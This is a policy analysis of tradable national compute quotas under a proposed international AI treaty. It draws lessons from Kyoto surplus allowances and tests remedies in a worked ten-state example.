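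Even quotas based on past use could create a surplus. Russia and Ukraine had one because their economies collapsed after the base year, and something similar could happen to a country that hosts foreign data centres. If the owners moved their chips elsewhere after the base year, the country would keep a quota it no longer needed. Negotiators might also add room for growth to win a reluctant government's support, and the Czech Republic's EU limit for 2020 shows how that can leave spare allowances.

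A rule like Article 3.7ter, the Doha rule that cancelled allowances above recent emissions, would prevent most such surpluses in compute quotas. But it would give a country with no data centres almost no quota, so governments that chose equal shares to help poor countries could not also adopt a strict version of it.

Some reported surpluses might be false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that three jurisdictions with compute rules all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. A state that hid some of its chips could report low use and sell the "unused" part of its quota while still running the hidden chips. That would be harder to detect than a false emissions figure, since official fuel statistics give a fairly good check on a country's carbon dioxide emissions.

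### What a state could do with a spare quota

A government that cannot use this year's quota loses little by selling it. Most governments that sold Kyoto allowances (AAUs) were in that position. Hungary and Ukraine sold far fewer AAUs than they had hoped.

More compute quotas would probably change hands than Kyoto's sales suggest. Kyoto's buyers had easy targets and were embarrassed to pay for hot air. Under equal shares, the United States would be more than 70 units short from the first day, and its government could defend the purchases as a matter of national security. However, compute can have military uses, so some states would refuse to sell to certain buyers at any price, whereas Hungary had little reason to care whether Spain or Japan got its Kyoto allowances.

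Leasing would suit a government that may want to use its quota later. It could rent out the quota for a few years, or let a foreign company build a data centre on its territory and use the quota there. The second arrangement resembles Joint Implementation, whose credits sold better than bare AAUs. But they sold better mainly because companies could use them in the EU carbon market, so this is only weak evidence for leasing.

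The chip trade itself offers better evidence. The November 2026 rule exists because companies can use American chips remotely through data centres in third countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains. A data centre would also bring the host country some jobs and tax revenue, and perhaps a share of the computing capacity.

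The leading states might dislike relying on data centres abroad, where another government could seize the chips or cut off the power. Under the Diffusion rule, approved American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of close partners. With limits like these, a leading state would prefer to use the quota at home, and leasing would work only if the quota could be transferred separately from the data centre.

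Some governments would rather save their quota until they have data centres of their own. Russia passed up a large income to save its allowances, then lost the use of them at Doha.

Technical progress makes saving compute more attractive than saving emission allowances, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whenever a country emits it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a quota saved for three years could train a model that would need 27 times as much compute today. But the same trend would give the cap's administrators a strong reason to cancel saved quotas or reduce their value, so a cautious government might sell at once.

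A country without AI services or chips may find it more useful to trade its spare quota for them than for cash. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reason for countries to join their agreement, and the Diffusion rule offered more chips in return for security commitments. The European Union's support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization is a Kyoto precedent for such non-cash incentives.

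The main danger for the seller is the order of delivery. If it handed over several years of quota and then waited for AI services, which the leader could withdraw at any time, it would have as little leverage as Japan had over Ukraine. Transferring the quota one year at a time would protect the seller better, because the leader could not stop the services without losing the next year's quota.

Countries with medium-sized AI industries could also pool their quotas. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that such countries, which it calls "bridge powers", could build frontier models together. It doesn't discuss quotas, but under equal shares these countries could buy or borrow quota from smaller partners, much as EU members shared a joint Kyoto target.

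Finally, a state could refuse to sell because it wants to slow down the leaders in AI. It may fear an AI accident or a rival with too much power. Kyoto provides almost no evidence about this motive, since there is no sign that Russia kept its allowances to make Japan or Spain emit less.

Whether refusing to sell works depends on how tight the cap is. Kyoto had so many spare allowances that buyers could easily have replaced any one seller. In the table, the leaders need every spare unit to maintain their present use, so they lose one unit for each unit another state withholds. But a small state with half a unit would give up real income for a very small effect. It would have more reason to withhold if many states did so together, but each would then be tempted to sell secretly at a high price.

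Poor states might find it hard to refuse to sell. Kyoto buyers had little power over Russia, but the United States can restrict the chips that nearly every country needs, and it could delay the next chip order of a government that withheld its quota on principle.

### When only two or three states are buying

The sharing rule also affects how many big buyers there are. With equal shares per state, both the United States and China would be short of compute. With population shares, China would have 11 spare units, which it would probably want for its own growth. If China kept them, the United States could buy at most 60 units from other states, giving it 64 with its own 4, well below its present 75.

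A single large buyer can often set a low price, especially near the end of a period, when unused quotas are about to expire. When Germany bought EU allowances in 2022, it needed them to comply, but the sellers had few other uses for their spare units by then and accepted €1 each.

Two rival buyers could push the price of quota above what either would pay just to use it. Suppose a unit is worth $10 to the United States and $8 to China for their own use. In an ordinary auction, the United States would win at just over $8. If each would also pay $5 to keep the unit from the other, China would bid up to $13 and the United States up to $15, so the seller would get just over $13. Kyoto buyers had no such reason to outbid each other, because Japan was no worse off when Spain met its target.

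Sellers could count on such prices only if they were free to sell to both sides. An American ally could hardly sell to China, and the United States might threaten to stop exporting chips to other countries that did. Each leader would then have its own group of sellers that could not sell to the other, and could pay them very little. Countries that trade heavily with both would have the most bargaining power but also face the most pressure. Some might split their quota between the two leaders to avoid offending either.

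The two leading states might also cooperate as buyers. Agreeing on a cap would already require some trust between them, and both would save money by not bidding against each other. Victor and colleagues expected fear of publicity to keep Kyoto buyers from joining forces, but this would be a weaker obstacle for two governments already running a joint agreement.

The two largest buyers, the United States and China, could also write the rules in their own favour. They are the first members of the council in charge of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. If such a council also ran a quota market, they could decide whether other states may save quotas and whom they may sell to. Most of the governments that restricted the old allowances at Doha had no stake in buying them cheaply. A council of buyers would have an interest in making quotas expire quickly, because sellers who cannot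 wait have to take the price they are offered.

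## What sales of unused compute quotas would do to a cap

Suppose ten states agree to use no more than 1,000 units of compute a year between them. Two lead the world in AI and receive quotas of 300 units each. The other eight receive quotas of 50 each, but they have few data centres and use only 5 each. The leaders would use as much as they could get. Every state obeys the treaty, and none can save unused quota for later years.

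The eight smaller states have 45 spare units each, or 360 in all:

| | Leader A | Leader B | Eight others together | Total use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sales | 300 | 300 | 40 | 640 |
| Leaders split the surplus | 480 | 480 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Leader A buys all of it | 660 | 300 | 40 | 1,000 |

The cap holds in every row, but sales raise total use by 56 per cent. How much harm this does depends on the cap's purpose.

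### Limiting total compute

If governments want the world to use less compute, for example to save electricity or slow AI down everywhere, the sales do harm because 360 units that would otherwise have stayed unused are now used, whichever leader buys them.

As with Kyoto, the harm also depends on what the leaders would have agreed to without trade. If they had insisted on 400 units each, total use without trade would have been 840, so trade would add only 160.

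A cap that rises quickly makes the surplus less important. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence until 2040. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the countries in the scenario let their production of compute and robots grow no more than fourfold each year. The United States has a national cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and permits have a market price. This system is closer to a national compute quota than the treaty drafts discussed earlier.

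If the ten states' quotas and use also grew fourfold each year, use would rise from 640 to 1,000 units in about four months even without sales. Selling the whole surplus would therefore make use reach any given level about four months sooner. Under a fixed cap, sales could add 360 units every year for as long as the eight states had no use for them.

### Limiting the largest training run or one state's lead

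Some governments may care more about who has the compute. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* lists ending AI races between countries among its aims. For these purposes, the last two rows of the table differ greatly, although total use is 1,000 in both. The leaders remain equal if they split the surplus, but if A buys all of it, A has 2.2 times as much compute as B.

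A single project can train a much larger model with 360 units of compute than eight projects can if they split those units. Emissions trading doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

A limit on the size of each training run would prevent leaders from using purchased quota for larger runs. Suppose a leader can put a third of its yearly compute into one run. Its largest run would use 100 units without sales, 160 if the leaders split the surplus, and 220 if it bought the entire surplus. A treaty limit of 100 units per run would prevent the larger runs however much quota the leader held. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on runs above 10^24 operations, which would work this way.

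Extra quota would still help the leader somewhat. With 660 units, it could do six runs of 100 instead of three, and it might learn from the extra experiments how to train a better model within the limit. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms partly for this reason. The leader could also improve its models after the main training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only that run, because measuring a model again after every adjustment would be impractical, but acknowledges that later work can make the model significantly more capable. Christoph warns that developers might also split a large job into pieces that each stay below the threshold.

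Another possibility is to limit what developers do with their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share it spends on making AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. Applied to leader A, these shares give:

| Leader A's compute | Capabilities research at 66 per cent | Capabilities research at 20 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
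| 300 (no sales) | 198 | 60 |
| 480 (half the surplus) | 317 | 96 |
| 660 (all the surplus) | 436 | 132 |

If A bought the whole surplus but spent only 20 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, it would do a third less of that research than if it bought nothing and spent 66 per cent. A government that mainly fears more capable AI should therefore worry more about the share of compute spent on capabilities research than about quota sales. Bornstein and Bedi, who are more concerned about energy, would instead cap only the compute that serves customers.

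A limit on total compute is easier to check than a limit on its use. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, without cooperation, states can learn roughly what compute and power infrastructure others have, but not what the chips are doing. They think states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. An early treaty might therefore have to rely on total quotas even if its aim was to prevent very large runs.

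### The case for letting states sell

Selling quota could be one of the few ways for poor states to earn money from compute, since it doesn't require them to build a data centre or win customers for it. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin, 2026), modelled trade in computing services among 85 countries. Several developing countries could produce compute cheaply, but they rarely became competitive exporters. Hardware accounts for most of the cost and sells at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Weak data laws, expensive finance or a lack of trust can easily cancel out the advantage of cheap electricity.

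The income would also give states a reason to join the treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that sharing AI resources could attract states not at the forefront of AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) suggests tying such benefits to compliance with safety rules. Tradable quotas would create this link almost automatically, since a state that left the treaty would have no quota to sell.

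Losing participants can raise total use more than allowing sales of the surplus would. Suppose the treaty bans sales and two of the eight states refuse to join as a result. If each of them later hosts 200 units for foreign companies, total use rises to 1,040 units, more than if all ten states had joined and traded freely.

However, those two states would need chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with approved AI regulation should be able to import the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions if necessary. With that much pressure available, the leaders might not need to pay small states to join. Few of these states would have the power over a compute treaty that Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol.

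Defenders of sales can also point out that both governments agree to each sale. The seller gives up quota it was not using, so its own data centres run as before.

### The case against

Sales would let the leading countries pay to exceed the limits they had accepted. A government that announced a limit of 300 units and then bought enough quota to use 660 would have obeyed the treaty, but its public might reasonably feel misled.

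The eight states would also earn money for not building data centres that they probably could not have built anyway. This would be easier to defend if the payment kept the compute unused, but here the payment lets a leader use it.

Consent means less when one side is much more powerful. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also stress that countries develop and govern AI within existing imbalances of power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises the scenario's proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, because it treats the host countries as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". A quota market would at least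 require the seller to agree, but this protects a small state very little if a leading AI state can cut off its chips.

Selling can also conflict with technological self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues list separately from economic growth as one of the main aims of sharing AI's benefits. Money from quota sales could help with growth, but a state that sold its 45 spare units for ten years could not expand its own computing beyond 5 units during that time. It might also sell too cheaply. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. If so, the right to run chips could become far more valuable, and a state that had sold it for a fixed price would miss the gain. Selling one year at a time would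 reduce both problems.

Some of those affected by a sale have no say in it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a joint international AI project, argues that states outside the race are likely to suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous AI. If so, the eight states might all be safer if none sold, but the money would still tempt each of them.

Leader B might also see A's purchases as a loophole and leave the treaty. The American government is already wary of third-party data centres abroad, which it targeted in the November 2026 rule (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It would probably object if China more than doubled its quota by buying from eight other states, even if the treaty allowed it.

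The objection about rivals seems the most serious in practice, because a treaty between two leaders ends if either leaves. But it applies mainly when one leader buys much more of the surplus than the other. The objection that the leaders are exceeding their limits applies even when they split the surplus equally.

### Kyoto's remedies in the ten-state example

Governments tried or proposed several remedies for surplus Kyoto allowances. AI researchers have not tested them on compute quotas, so the results below are inferences from the example. The table assumes that the leaders buy as much as the rules allow:

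| Rule | Units sold | Total use | Each leader if they buy equally | Leader A if only A buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free sales | 360 | 1,000 | 480 | 660 |
| Quotas equal to recent use | 0 | 640 | 300 | 300 |
| Cancel all unused quota before sale | 0 | 640 | 300 | 300 |
| Cancel one unit for each unit sold | 180 | 820 | 390 | 480 |
| Buyers limited to 2 per cent of their own quota | 12 | 652 | 306 | 306 |
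| Buyers limited to 20 per cent of their own quota | 120 | 760 | 360 | 360 |
| Ban on resale only | 360 | 1,000 | 480 | 660 |
| Earmarked proceeds only | 360 | 1,000 | 480 | 660 |

The figures for total use and units sold assume that both leaders buy.

### Allocation by recent use

If each state receives only what it has recently used, the leaders get 300 units each, the others get 5 each, and no state has a surplus to sell. But this works only if governments lower the cap to 640. If they keep it at 1,000 and share it in proportion to recent use, each leader receives about 469 units for free and each of the others about 8. Total use could then reach almost 980 without any sales, and the smaller states would earn nothing.

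Even with the lower cap, the eight states would have little reason to join a treaty that froze them at 5 units. Governments could give them 10 units each, which would leave at most 40 to sell and limit total use to 680. The leaders might also disagree about the rule. According to the LessWrong review of *AI 2040*, robot quotas would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because countries would have to agree on how to share them. Quotas based on population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to quotas based on the number of robots each country already had. For compute, where the United States is far ahead, the two sides would probably swap positions.

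Inspectors would have to establish how much compute each state used before the treaty began. States would want to overstate this earlier use to get a larger quota, and understate their use afterwards. Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips with a mix of supply-chain records, intelligence, power monitoring and inspections. These methods can more easily show how many chips a state has than how heavily it used them two years earlier, so installed chips may be a better basis for quotas than past computation. Companies could still rush to install chips before the count.

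### Cancelling unused quota

Letting unused quota expire at the end of the year would not help, because the eight states would sell it before then. The treaty would have to cancel it before anyone could sell it, much as the Doha rules cancelled new allowances above recent emissions. That would keep total use at 640, but it would take away the smaller states' income from selling quota and make them less likely to join.

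Letting unused quotas expire would also encourage waste. A state could run pointless computations to use up its quota, or invite companies from a leading AI state to build data centres and use the quota there. Inspectors would have to distinguish real work from filler, which would be much harder than counting chips.

Cancelling one unit for every unit sold is a compromise. The eight states could sell 180 units, and total use would be 820. They might lose less than half of their income from sales, because a smaller supply should raise the price. But A could still reach 480 units if it bought all 180.

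It might be better for the leaders to buy all 360 spare units from the eight states and cancel them. Total use would stay at 640, and the smaller states would still have an income. Western governments were unlikely to make such a transfer under Kyoto, but here each leader would have a selfish reason to contribute, since cancelling the units would keep the other at 300. They would have to agree on how to share the cost, and each would want the other to pay more.

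Harack and colleagues note that a state receiving cash may not have to give any verifiable assurances. In this case, however, inspectors would still have to check that the eight states did not use the units they had given up. That should be fairly easy in countries with few data centres and harder if they later built more.

### Limits on buyers

The Doha limit of 2 per cent would let each leader buy 6 units, so sales would add only 12 units to total use. But the eight states would be competing to sell just 12 of their 360 surplus units, and the price could fall almost to zero. A limit of 20 per cent would let them sell 120 units, a third of the surplus, while neither leader could use more than 360 units.

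A limit on how much a state may hold would serve a similar purpose. If no state could hold more than 400 units, each leader could buy up to 100, and total use would be at most 840. A could get more than 100 units ahead of B only if B sold some of its own quota or left some unused. This rule would suit governments that worry about one state's lead, but it would not prevent a very large training run, since A could still put most of its 400 units into one.

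Inspectors would have to know who uses the compute. A company from leader A could rent a data centre in one of the eight states, and the compute it used would count against that state's quota. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a leader could combine rented capacity in all eight countries with its own. Without rules on renting, a limit on quota purchases would mostly change where the chips are located.

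The American Diffusion rule would have restricted this kind of expansion. According to Rhodium Group, an approved company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced compute in the United States and its close partners. Under the same rule, a leader with 300 units at home could use at most 100 more in the eight smaller states. Total use would then be at most 840, the same as with a holding limit of 400.

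### A ban on resale

Banning resale would stop middlemen from buying cheaply and selling at a profit, as Interblue did with Slovakia's allowances. The ban alone would not change the total or the leaders' shares, because the eight states could still sell directly to the leaders.

A ban on resale is useful in combination with a limit on buyers. Suppose each leader may buy 60 units, but leader A persuades a small state to buy 60 more from its neighbours and pass them on to A. A limit that counted only direct purchases from the original holders would allow this, but a ban on resale would make it illegal.

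Few states would refuse to join over a ban on resale, though buyers might pay a little less if they could not sell quota they didn't need. An official registry could easily block a second transfer of the same units, but it would not reveal a buyer renting out the computing time. Harack and colleagues write that a state receiving access to another state's compute would need auditable systems to prevent unauthorised resale. A quota treaty would need similar systems for cloud services.

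### Earmarking the proceeds

Under the equivalent of a green investment scheme, sellers would spend the revenue from quota sales on AI safety, much as Christoph suggests for the revenue from permit auctions. In the ten-state example, this would leave total use at 1,000 but might make the extra computing less dangerous.

A requirement to spend the money from quota sales on safety would be even harder to judge than Kyoto's schemes, because nobody can say how many units of compute a good safety evaluation offsets. The money might also replace safety spending the eight states had already planned, the same problem as with Ukraine's school repairs. And the states would have less reason to join if they could not use the money for schools or hospitals.

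Earmarking part of the compute would be easier to audit. For example, the treaty could require a leader that bought 180 units to use 60 of them for safety research. The eight states would lose little, though buyers might offer a lower price. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored compute.

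The treaty would also have to set a baseline. If the leader already used 30 of its own 300 units for safety research, it could move that work to the new units and use the freed 30 for something else. The requirement of 60 would then add only 30 units of safety research.

Auditors could also make mistakes about what counts as safety research. Dean and Larsen think that the basic version of these reports would be too easy to cheat on, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a leader's total compute, then after buying the whole surplus A could misreport about 40 units, as much as the eight smaller states use together.
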